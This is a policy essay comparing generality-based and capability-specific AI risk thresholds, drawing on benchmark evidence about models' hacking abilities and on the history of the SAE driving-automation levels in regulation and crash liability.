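The most direct evidence on dangerous abilities comes from Ren and colleagues, who compared chat models' general scores with their scores on tests of hazardous knowledge. The correlation was 88% for biology, 81% for chemistry and 86% for cybersecurity. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 82% between the math sections of two American college entrance exams. In 2024, a model's general score was therefore a good guide to its hazardous knowledge.

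Zhu ran a stricter test on ordinary work skills, hiding each of four work-related tests in turn and predicting its results from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven scores accounted for 77% of the variation. More detailed profiles raised that to 81%, but only with the best-fitting type of statistical model.

Correlations like these can still be of little use to regulators, because they describe a wide range of models. *Safetywashing* covered models ranging from one with half a billion parameters to some of the largest open models of the time. Regulators seldom need help telling such different models apart, but they do have to make decisions about the newest models, which are all close in general ability.

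A calculation shows how much this matters. Take the cybersecurity correlation of 0.86, and treat it as an ordinary linear one. Squaring it gives 0.74, so general ability accounts for 74% of the variation in cybersecurity scores and leaves 26% unexplained. Now compare only leading models, and suppose that their general scores spread a quarter as widely. Variation depends on the square of the spread, so the explained part shrinks to a sixteenth of its former size, while the unexplained part stays the same:

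explained share = (0.74 ÷ 16) ÷ (0.74 ÷ 16 + 0.26) ≈ 0.15

Changing only which models are compared lowers the correlation from 0.86 to about 0.39, so general ability accounts for 15% of the variation instead of 74%.

The unexplained part also determines how often a model will surprise people. Suppose that danger begins two standard deviations above the average cybersecurity score, and consider models one standard deviation above average in general ability. If the scores follow a bell curve, slightly more than 1% of those models will be over the danger line. A regulator who approved a hundred of them on their general scores should therefore expect to approve about one dangerous model.

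### Three models that look alike on science

Real test results show the same problem. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model (anyone can download its weights). The table gives selected results, in per cent, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
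|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Building attacks from known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

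GLM-5.2 scores nearly the same as Mythos Preview on science and mathematics, but it gets less than half as far at building attacks. This mismatch arises partly because all three models get close to full marks in mathematics, so that test cannot separate them. GLM-5.2 is far behind on PortBench, which is harder, so a general index with enough hard tests would have predicted that it would be worse at building attacks.

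GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are a more serious problem for the forecast. They score about the same on PortBench, and GPT-5.5's small lead on hacking puzzles could be chance, but Mythos Preview is 16.5 points ahead on ExploitBench, far more than chance would produce. Its lead at fixing faults in code gives some hint of this difference, but the science and mathematics results give none. Even hacking puzzle scores would have been a poor guide to the more dangerous skill that ExploitBench tests.

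### Narrow tools and uneven generalists

Some AI systems can be dangerous without being general. Biological design tools, for example, learn from data such as protein structures or gene sequences and propose new designs. Many cannot hold a conversation or sit an exam, so they would get a very low general score or none. But the ability that helps a scientist design a medicine might also help someone with the right training design something harmful. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its index despite being very capable in their own field.

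A generality threshold set high enough to exempt ordinary chatbots would also exempt these tools. A capability threshold can cover them, but only if the rule applies to specialised models. A company's policy for its own general-purpose models does not cover a tool that a university laboratory releases.

Other systems are general without being especially dangerous in a given field. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it published a table in which the model led on nineteen varied benchmarks. The same model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of complete cyberattacks on which Mythos Preview later scored 29%. Meta's Muse Spark also scored 0%.

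Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, from July 2026, is a similar case. The blogger scaling01 writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that its published results appear to put it level with the best American models, but goes on to question that reading. The British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it never achieved the most severe result, the ability to run any code on the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

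Kimi K3 was weak only by comparison with those models. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It might meet a threshold for attacks on small, poorly defended networks but would not meet one for attacks on well-protected browsers, and a general score cannot distinguish between those two dangers.

### A seven-month jump in exploitation

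Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a dangerous ability exceeding its trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

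The jump was in exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It is unclear whether Mythos Preview was also much better at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 organisations reported serious flaws at more than three times the 2025 rate, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so some of the increase may be due to that spending. In curl, a heavily checked code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Even "cyberattacks" may therefore be too broad a category for a threshold, which is a problem for lists of specific dangers as well as for general capability scores.

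The seven months measure a departure from the trend in cybersecurity, so they do not prove that a general index would not have shown the jump. Anterola and colleagues' broader measure also showed unusually fast progress at Mythos Preview. But *Claude Mythos #3*, a newsletter post by Mowshowitz, describes an analysis in which the model broke the trend for Anthropic's models but not the trend across all companies. Another researcher disputes that the analysis is meaningful. A regulator who watched general scores might have had some warning, but could not have learned from them that the danger involved exploits.

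A regulator could allow for such jumps by setting a lower threshold. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, seven months of progress is about 8 points (14 × 7 ÷ 12), so to cover another model like Mythos Preview, the regulator would have to set the general threshold about 8 points below the level where serious hacking ability usually appears. That would also cover ordinary models up to seven months before they reached that level. Allowing for the upper end of Epoch's interval, 13 months, would require a margin of about 15 points.

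### Cost and room for dispute

Once test results exist, the method of Ho and colleagues can compute general capability scores in a few seconds. Anyone can also check the overall ranking against other data. *Messier* (2026), which collects existing results from tests of AI agents, ranks 74 models in a similar order to Epoch's index, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

Using a general capability score instead of testing for specific dangers saves more in some fields than in others. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 for two Claude models and about $1 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experts first have to build the network, but after that even ten runs are cheap. Laboratory trials in biology are much slower and more expensive, so a general score saves the most in biology, where a mistake could also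 do the most harm.

A general index requires less testing partly because it omits some fields. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* reports that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, and that Epoch had to add 34 to build a cybersecurity version. A regulator who wanted the general score to reflect hacking ability would have to run some of the same tests that the score was supposed to replace.

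The claim that general scores are hard to contest is weaker. A company near a cut-off would have several grounds for appeal:

- **Uncertainty.** Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, which is about four months of progress at the recent rate.
- **The choice of tests.** Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning. They add that splitting one test into two similar halves would double its weight, although the questions would be the same.
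- **Public tests.** Developers can train for these, deliberately or not. GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 14 points on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, and by 38 on PortBench, which is not. Its developer placed its coding ability between two recent Claude models, while CAISI's private test put it well below an older one.

Lewis (2026) objects in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has a reliable unit like the degree Celsius, which always means the same amount of extra heat. This matters little for a simple cut-off, which depends only on whether a model is above the line. It matters much more for a rule based on the speed of progress, like the triggers for automated AI research, because doubling a rate means nothing unless the units are equal.

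### Dangers nobody listed

Some dangers are missing from companies' lists by choice. Bengio and colleagues describe AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, all of which are already happening. Companies use severity tests that exclude most such harms from their frontier frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope between editions, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems. A generality threshold would not correct these omissions, because the people who made them already knew about the dangers.

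Anthropic's treatment of cyberattacks is a more worrying case. In its earlier policy, Anthropic acknowledged that the ability to automate sophisticated attacks could pose serious risks, but said the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear. As Anterola and colleagues point out, it dropped the category from the February 2026 version without settling the question. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered so dangerous that it restricted access and set up a programme to help secure critical software.

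The list had failed within about two months. The gap in Anthropic's policy meant it had no commitment to respond to cyber abilities, but it was still testing for them and acted on what it found. This suggests that companies should test for more dangers than they have thresholds for.

There are no tests for dangers that no one has thought of, so nobody can check directly whether general scores predict them. Epoch proposes checking indirectly by finding an unusual skill that developers have not trained for and seeing whether models' scores on it follow the general factor. If they do, that supports the deep explanation, and general progress would be a warning of unknown dangers. Otherwise, regulators might learn more from what developers are training their models to do. The check is difficult because outsiders do not know what is in the training data.

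### Which safeguard to apply

Even if a general threshold gives a correct warning, the developer has to decide which safeguards the model needs. Anthropic separated its capability thresholds from its safety levels so that it could match safeguards to specific abilities, and a general level gives a developer still less guidance for that decision.

A general score also doesn't show how well a model's safeguards work. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but never refused to help build exploits in ten realistic tasks. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI tested. Ren and colleagues found that the more capable chat models of 2024 tended to be somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

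Defenders of generality thresholds can reply that the first safeguard should be a search for new dangers. When a model's general score passes a set level, or rises unusually fast, the developer would have to search many fields, including those with no threshold. Specialists could try to misuse the model in their own area. Testers could compare its results with what the general index predicts and investigate wherever it did much better. Ho and colleagues' method already produces these comparisons, and they showed Claude's strength in coding.

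The method would produce many false alarms, but these are tolerable because an alarm would only require a search. In simulations, it usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when there had been none. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend it for flagging possible accelerations "for further investigation".

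The rule would still have to specify who searches, for how long and with what access, or a company could satisfy it with a brief search that found nothing. It would also need a separate provision to cover biological design tools.

### The arguments that remain

The most convincing argument for tracking generality is that high general capability is a reason to look for danger. Abilities rise together across the whole range of models, so a model with far greater general capability than its predecessors is likely to be more capable in some harmful ways too. Testers who work only from a list check only for dangers they already know about. A general score takes almost no extra work to calculate once the test results exist, and a threshold based on it can require a wider search before anyone knows what the search will find. General scores can serve this purpose even if they do not rank similar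 models correctly or identify the right safeguard.

The case for specific thresholds is most convincing once a test for the danger exists. Testers can then measure the danger directly instead of predicting it from a general score. Those predictions are least reliable for the newest models, which present most of the difficult decisions. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, calls whether Mythos is AGI a red herring, because AI can do harm without it. Specific thresholds would be useful even if dangerous abilities closely followed general ability, since one exceptional model could cause severe harm before its general score reached the cut-off. A direct test of exploit development would have distinguished Mythos Preview from GPT-5.5 and shown the developer that controls on hacking should come first.

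## How regulators have used the driving automation levels

Morris and colleagues compared their levels of AGI to the levels of driving automation. SAE International, a standards body for automotive and aerospace engineers, first published the driving levels in 2014 as a document called J3016. SAE largely adopted five levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had drawn up and added a sixth for full automation. It wrote the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

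### How J3016 divides the work of driving

The levels rest on three definitions:

- The dynamic driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic. It covers steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Deciding where and when to travel is not part of it.
- The fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle. A person may take over the driving, or the person or the system may bring the vehicle to a stable stop, for instance on the hard shoulder.
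- The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a feature is designed to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day.

A feature's level depends on who does each part of the work and whether the feature works only in certain conditions.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Fallback | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
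| 1, Driver Assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | A person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Anywhere a typical driver could reasonably drive |

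Suppose a car is moving slowly along a motorway with its automation on and reaches a crash scene the system cannot handle. With a Level 2 feature, the driver should already be watching and should act without waiting for an alert. A Level 3 feature alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over, and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they do. A Level 4 feature may also give an alert, but if nobody responds it brings the car to a safe stop, so the person could be asleep.

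Each level describes a feature rather than a whole car, so one car might offer Level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Automatic emergency braking does not count as driving automation because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's role.

### What a level leaves out

SAE International writes that J3016 imposes no requirements and does not evaluate how well a system performs. Its levels are "nominal, rather than ordinal", so the numbers name different arrangements without ranking them. Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 2, or to arrive later.

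Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed tracks, where barriers keep everyone else out of the way. They are Level 4 because no passenger ever has to take over. SAE points out that a Level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build than such a shuttle. A car system that has to deal with junctions, cyclists and parked lorries on most roads can also be far more capable than the shuttle, but it is still Level 2 if the driver has to supervise it. The levels correctly show that the car needs a driver and the shuttle doesn't, but they don't show which vehicle crashes more often.

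A full description of a feature must therefore include both its level and its operational design domain. SAE acknowledges that these are separate dimensions and that it combined them into one set of levels for simplicity.

The manufacturer assigns the level. According to SAE, no complete set of tests could establish it, because the level expresses how the maker intends people to use the feature. Three examples in J3016 show how far this goes:

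- A Level 5 feature does not automatically drop to Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot drive on.
- A person who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still, for purposes of classification, the person ready to take over.
- A prototype that its maker intends to be Level 4 is Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver supervising it throughout.

J3016 is in this respect closer to Morris and colleagues' autonomy scale than to their performance levels.

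### Where the levels helped

By 2013 the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had its own five-level scheme, and Germany had another. In September 2016 NHTSA replaced its scheme with SAE's in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy. The international association of carmakers also aligned its levels with SAE's. By 2018 the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking was calling SAE's J3016 the de facto global standard, citing its use by the US Department of Transportation. Engineers, lawyers and officials in different countries could now use "Level 3" to mean the same division of work.

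NHTSA also used the levels to decide which crashes companies must report. Its June 2021 order covered vehicles whose automation was in use within 30 seconds of a crash. Companies had to report serious crashes involving either Level 2 driver assistance or automated driving systems, SAE's term for Levels 3 to 5, but they had to report minor crashes only for automated driving systems. The distinction makes sense because an automated driving system does all the driving, so even a minor crash is evidence of how well the system drives. The lighter requirement for Level 2 still gave NHTSA information about the most serious crashes involving driver assistance.

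The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules apply in many countries inside and outside Europe, took a similar approach to lane-keeping. In 2020 its members adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rules for a Level 3 feature. The regulation initially allowed a car to drive itself at up to 60 km/h on roads that were closed to pedestrians and cyclists and had a physical barrier between opposing traffic. A later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

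Regulation 157 uses the level to identify the kind of feature it covers, then adds requirements that J3016 lacks. For example, the car must check that the driver is available and record when the system is in control. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins an emergency stop. In that time a car covers about 167 metres at 60 km/h and about 361 metres at 130 km/h. A carmaker could not have worked out from J3016's "at least several seconds" how far ahead the system had to be able to cope.

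UNECE (2024) later wrote separate minimum safety requirements for driver control assistance systems, which it treats as Level 2 because they "support — but do not replace — a driver". The requirements were in force by November 2025, and Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that manufacturers had to prove compliance through certification and scenario-based tests, with a particular focus on how the car monitors its driver. In countries that apply both sets of UN rules, a feature that a company declares to be Level 2 is still regulated, but under different rules.

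In all these cases the levels work mainly as scope conditions, and the regulator decides separately what the rules require.

### The boundary at Level 3

The levels worked less well where the important duties began at Level 3 and little applied below it. SAE International notes that some American states have defined "autonomous" vehicles to mean roughly those at Level 3 or above. California's testing rules, the best-known example, refer to SAE Levels 3, 4 and 5 and exclude driver assistance that needs a person's constant control or active monitoring. In 2020 a company testing a vehicle at Level 3 or above needed a permit, trained test drivers and $5 million in insurance or similar cover. It also had to report collisions and, each year, how often its test drivers had taken over from the system.

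In October 2020, Tesla began giving some customers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software for city streets. California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked whether the cars were now autonomous. In letters that November and December, a Tesla lawyer replied that the feature was firmly Level 2 and that the company expected it to stay there when released to all customers. The software could steer, brake and turn at junctions, but Tesla said it might not recognise or respond to things such as construction zones, emergency vehicles and debris on the road, so a driver had to watch at all times. The department accepted the Level 2 classification, which let Tesla have customers try the software on public roads without the permit and reports that California required for testing autonomous vehicles.

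Tesla's classification was reasonable given what the software could then do, since a system that may miss an ambulance needs a supervisor, and Level 2 means a driver must supervise. But J3016 ties the level to the design intent for the finished product, and Tesla had been selling the package since 2016 as a route to cars that would drive themselves. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was also publicly predicting that this would happen soon. According to the department's notes of a call in March 2021, a Tesla engineer told officials that Musk's statements did not match engineering reality. The classification depended on whether officials considered Tesla's intent for the next release or for the product it eventually hoped to sell. J3016 does not explain how to choose when a company gives different answers to customers and regulators.

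Suppose two companies run identical software on the same streets, each with a person at the wheel who is ready to brake. One company calls the software driver assistance, and the other calls it a prototype for a driverless taxi. J3016 classifies the first system as Level 2 and the second as Level 4, and California requires a testing permit only for the second. Pedestrians face the same software in both cases, and they may even be safer around the taxi prototype because its company has to train its test drivers.

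In December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in prototype self-driving cars without a permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under state law because an employee was monitoring them, and that Tesla owners did not need permits to use Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot. California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber withdrew them. Officials could hold Uber to its intent because it had openly described the cars as self-driving prototypes, so rules that depend on intent are hardest on companies that are frank about what they are building.

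In January 2022, after videos had shown dangerous use of Tesla's software and federal investigations had begun, the California department told the company that it was reconsidering its view. The boundary has not changed, however. State law defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle without a person's active physical control or monitoring, and the department's 2025 proposal to open testing to heavy trucks kept that definition. California has instead tried to bring marketing in line with the labels, and since 2023 it has barred carmakers and dealers from naming or advertising partial automation in a way that suggests the car is autonomous.

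### The critics and SAE's defence

The most detailed criticism comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety. He argues that J3016 is a poor basis for safety rules because a feature can meet the definition of its level without being safe. For example, Levels 2 and 3 both depend on a person paying some attention. SAE International describes monitoring that attention as useful mainly at those two levels, but neither definition requires the car to do it. Koopman and the law professor William Widen have also argued that regulators should treat public trials of software as tests of automated vehicles if the maker ultimately intends the software to drive unsupervised, which would mean that Tesla's customers were acting as test drivers.

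Koopman's alternative replaces the six levels with four modes, based on what the person in the car has to do:

- **Assistive:** the person drives, and the car helps.
- **Supervised:** the car does most of the driving, and the person watches and steps in.
- **Automated:** the car is responsible for driving safely, without a person watching.
- **Testing:** a trained test driver supervises automation that is still under development.

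The testing mode directly addresses the problem in California. Regulators could ask whether a system was unfinished and who was supervising it, instead of guessing what its maker planned for later years. Someone would still have to decide when software that changes every few weeks is finished, and a company would have a reason to call it finished early. The modes also leave out the operational design domain, so, like the levels, they give little information about how difficult the driving is.

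Brad Templeton, an entrepreneur who advised Google's early self-driving car project, objects to the idea of levels because numbering them from 0 to 5 suggests that every company must progress step by step from assisting drivers to replacing them. Google's project, which became Waymo, went straight to vehicles that need no driver and gradually expanded where they could operate. Templeton thinks where a vehicle can drive is more informative than what the human still has to do. SAE agrees that the numbers are not a ranking, but few people will read 2, 3 and 4 as unordered names, especially when they are labeled "partial", "conditional" and "high".

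SAE argues that J3016 classifies features and was never meant to certify them, so a regulator who treats Level 4 as proof of safety has misread it. Barbara Wendling, chair of the committee responsible for the standard, told Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021) that the committee was trying to keep it at a "high 'Constitution' level" while other groups worked out specific areas in detail. SAE International's own magazine nevertheless called the classification "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). The argument has continued in academic journals, including in *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), an article on the standard's evolution and its critics. One of its five authors works at the German institute whose levels SAE adopted.

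The defence is convincing about safety, since J3016 repeatedly warns against reading a level as a grade, but it is less convincing about scope. SAE says one purpose of standardising the levels is to settle the scope of laws and regulations, so California used them as SAE had recommended. The weakness came from giving legal force to a label that the manufacturer assigns and nobody can fully test.

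### Britain's self-driving test

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a "self-driving test" instead of levels. To pass, a vehicle must have been designed or adapted by its maker with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally using that feature. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings so that they can step in immediately.

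The government applies the test to a feature in particular locations and circumstances, so an authorisation might cover a car on motorways in daylight but not the same car in a city. The Act requires ministers to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorisation must also name a company responsible for how the vehicle drives, which affects liability as well as approval.

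The enclosed shuttle from earlier is Level 4 as soon as its maker assigns that level, but under a test like Britain's the maker would also have to show that it could run its route safely. (Some shuttles run on private tracks, where road law doesn't apply.) The Level 2 car would fail the test however well it drove, because a person has to monitor it. If its maker later claimed that drivers could stop watching on motorways, the government would have to be satisfied that this was true before authorising the feature for that use.

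Britain has therefore kept a boundary very close to the one between Level 2 and Level 3, and has added a public decision about whether a vehicle is good enough to cross it. This protects people from makers that overstate what their vehicles can do. It is less effective against understatement, because intention is still part of the test and a company can avoid authorisation by insisting that the driver must always monitor the car. The Act limits the commercial advantage of doing so by restricting the marketing of unauthorised features as self-driving.

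Most of the British scheme has not yet taken effect. In June 2025 the government announced that it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxi-like services from spring 2026 and that it planned to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027.

### The UN rules of 2026

The UN's vehicle forum has also moved towards judging whether a particular system is safe enough. On 24 June 2026, it adopted the first international rules for automated driving systems in general, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The earlier Regulation 157 covered only one kind of feature. The new rules come in two versions. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists one as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries in countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The other is a global technical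 regulation that can also suit countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Manufacturers have to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that their system is safe enough to use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, contrasts this with setting a single measure of performance that every vehicle must meet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the main duties:

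- Manufacturers must run an audited safety management system that covers the automation's whole life.
- They must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human, using simulation, track tests and trials on real roads.
- They must monitor and report on performance after the vehicles go on sale.
- Every vehicle must record safety-relevant data.

These duties are the same whether the manufacturer chooses Level 3 or Level 4. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, describes the approach as "technology neutral and use-case agnostic". A motorway feature and a driverless taxi must meet the same general requirements, but each manufacturer has to provide evidence that suits its own vehicle and conditions. An authority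 therefore has to judge a long argument, which takes more expertise than reading a level number and leaves more room for two authorities to disagree.

J3016's concepts are still in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation requires the safety case to show that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task. The boundary below Level 3 also remains, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the framework does not cover assisted driving. A manufacturer can still avoid the safety case by requiring a driver to supervise, although the UN's separate rules for driver assistance then apply in countries that have adopted them.

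Laws based on the new framework will differ between countries. A country that votes for a technical regulation of this kind commits to considering it but does not have to adopt it. At the drafting group's meeting in January 2026, the American representative said the United States would publish the draft regulation for public comment. China's representative described a national regulation based on the same draft, with additional and more detailed provisions.

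The levels are under revision. ISO has marked its counterpart to J3016, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as due for revision. A UN working group on automated driving is to meet in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its agenda, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes an item called "SAE J3016-2026". The group also plans to discuss what happens when a car switches from automated driving to driver assistance mid-journey. The person at the wheel then has to start supervising again, and a different set of UN rules applies to the active feature.

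## Responsibility and driver expectations under the driving levels

When a car returns control to a person, that person has to know that they must now watch the road. If they fail to watch and the car hits someone, a court has to decide who is responsible. Most of the evidence on both points concerns Level 2 systems, because those are the systems people own.

### Why a level does not settle liability

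J3016 seems to offer a simple rule for deciding who is responsible for a crash. Up to Level 2, a person watches the road, so that person is responsible. From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors the road while it is on, so the company behind the system is responsible.

The rule fails as law because the roles SAE assigns don't settle who is liable. A court asks whether somebody was careless, whether a product was defective, and whether either of these caused the injury. It can find both carelessness and a defect. A driver who looks away is careless, but the manufacturer may also have sold a car that made looking away too easy. At Level 3, a court could blame a person who ignored a clear and timely request to take over, even though the system was driving when it made the request.

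What drivers expect can also affect who pays. Florida has two tests for a defective design: whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

### The test driver in Tempe

In March 2018 a prototype Uber self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over when necessary. Uber meant the finished system to drive without anyone's help, so under J3016 the prototype counted as at least Level 4. If levels decided responsibility, Vasquez would have had little more of it than a passenger.

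Prosecutors, however, charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that Vasquez pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and that the judge imposed three years of supervised probation. Vasquez had denied using a phone at the time of the crash, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that Vasquez had been watching television on one, according to Riess and Sottile's *Uber self-driving car test driver pleads guilty to endangerment*.

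Uber faced no criminal charge, a county prosecutor having concluded in 2019 that there was no basis for one. But the NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and that its software repeatedly changed how it classified her and did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and had cut the test crew from two people to one. The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers among the contributing factors.

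This may be an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person who had only limited control over an automated system, but was closest to it, absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers.

The Tempe crash partly fits the idea. Vasquez had no say in the software, the disabled automatic braking or the size of the crew, and the company that made those choices was not prosecuted. But Vasquez could have braked, and the job was to watch the road. Vasquez therefore deserved some of the blame, but so did the company. Staying alert for hours beside a machine that seldom needs help is also hard, as aviation researchers had already found with pilots.

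### The Florida verdict against Tesla

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest test of whether a low level protects a manufacturer. Both sides accepted that Autopilot was Level 2. The facts below come mainly from a 2025 pretrial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*.

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. He pressed the accelerator, which raised the speed from 45 to 62 mph and overrode the cruise control. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to the SUV. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the SUV and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake.

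McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that noticing stop signs was his job. He also believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. So he understood his role, which a level describes, but was wrong about what the system could handle, which a level does not describe.

Tesla had evidence that McGee was a risky user. In three months the system had recorded 23 "strikeouts", its penalty for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane country road.

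Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of faulty manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but let the main claims go to a jury. According to *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025), she reasoned that McGee's admitted carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision.

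The plaintiffs said the design was defective because it did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, had no camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and did not brake for hazards outside the lane. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that only one 2019 model from any manufacturer restricted its system to mapped roads, and that no car of that year could have stopped in these conditions with the driver's foot on the accelerator.

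In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Electrek (2026), it awarded $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement offer. The $43 million is Tesla's one-third share of roughly $130 million in total compensatory damages. The split of fault did not reduce the punitive damages, because they punish one defendant's conduct. The award against Tesla therefore came to $243 million, even though the company had the smaller share of the fault. McGee was not a defendant, and Fortune (2025) reported that he had settled a separate suit.

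An earlier jury had reached the opposite result. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking and the jury found Tesla not to blame. Autopilot was Level 2 in both cases, but the verdicts differed because the facts about the drivers, the victims and the evidence were different.

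*Benavides* fits the moral crumple zone less well than Tempe does. Tesla tried to put all the blame on the driver, and the jury refused. McGee also had a great deal of control, since he was pressing the accelerator. The kind of proceeding matters because prosecutors in Arizona had to prove a crime against a particular defendant, and they chose an individual, while the Florida plaintiffs could sue the manufacturer over its design and ask a jury to divide the fault.

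### How lawyers used the levels

The levels did not decide the Florida case, but Tesla and its supporters relied on SAE's work in three different arguments.

Tesla argued that SAE's guidance gives the driver of a Level 2 car "ultimate responsibility" for deciding when and where to use the system. This fairly describes the driver's role, but it doesn't settle whether a manufacturer should let drivers use the system on roads that its own manual rules out.

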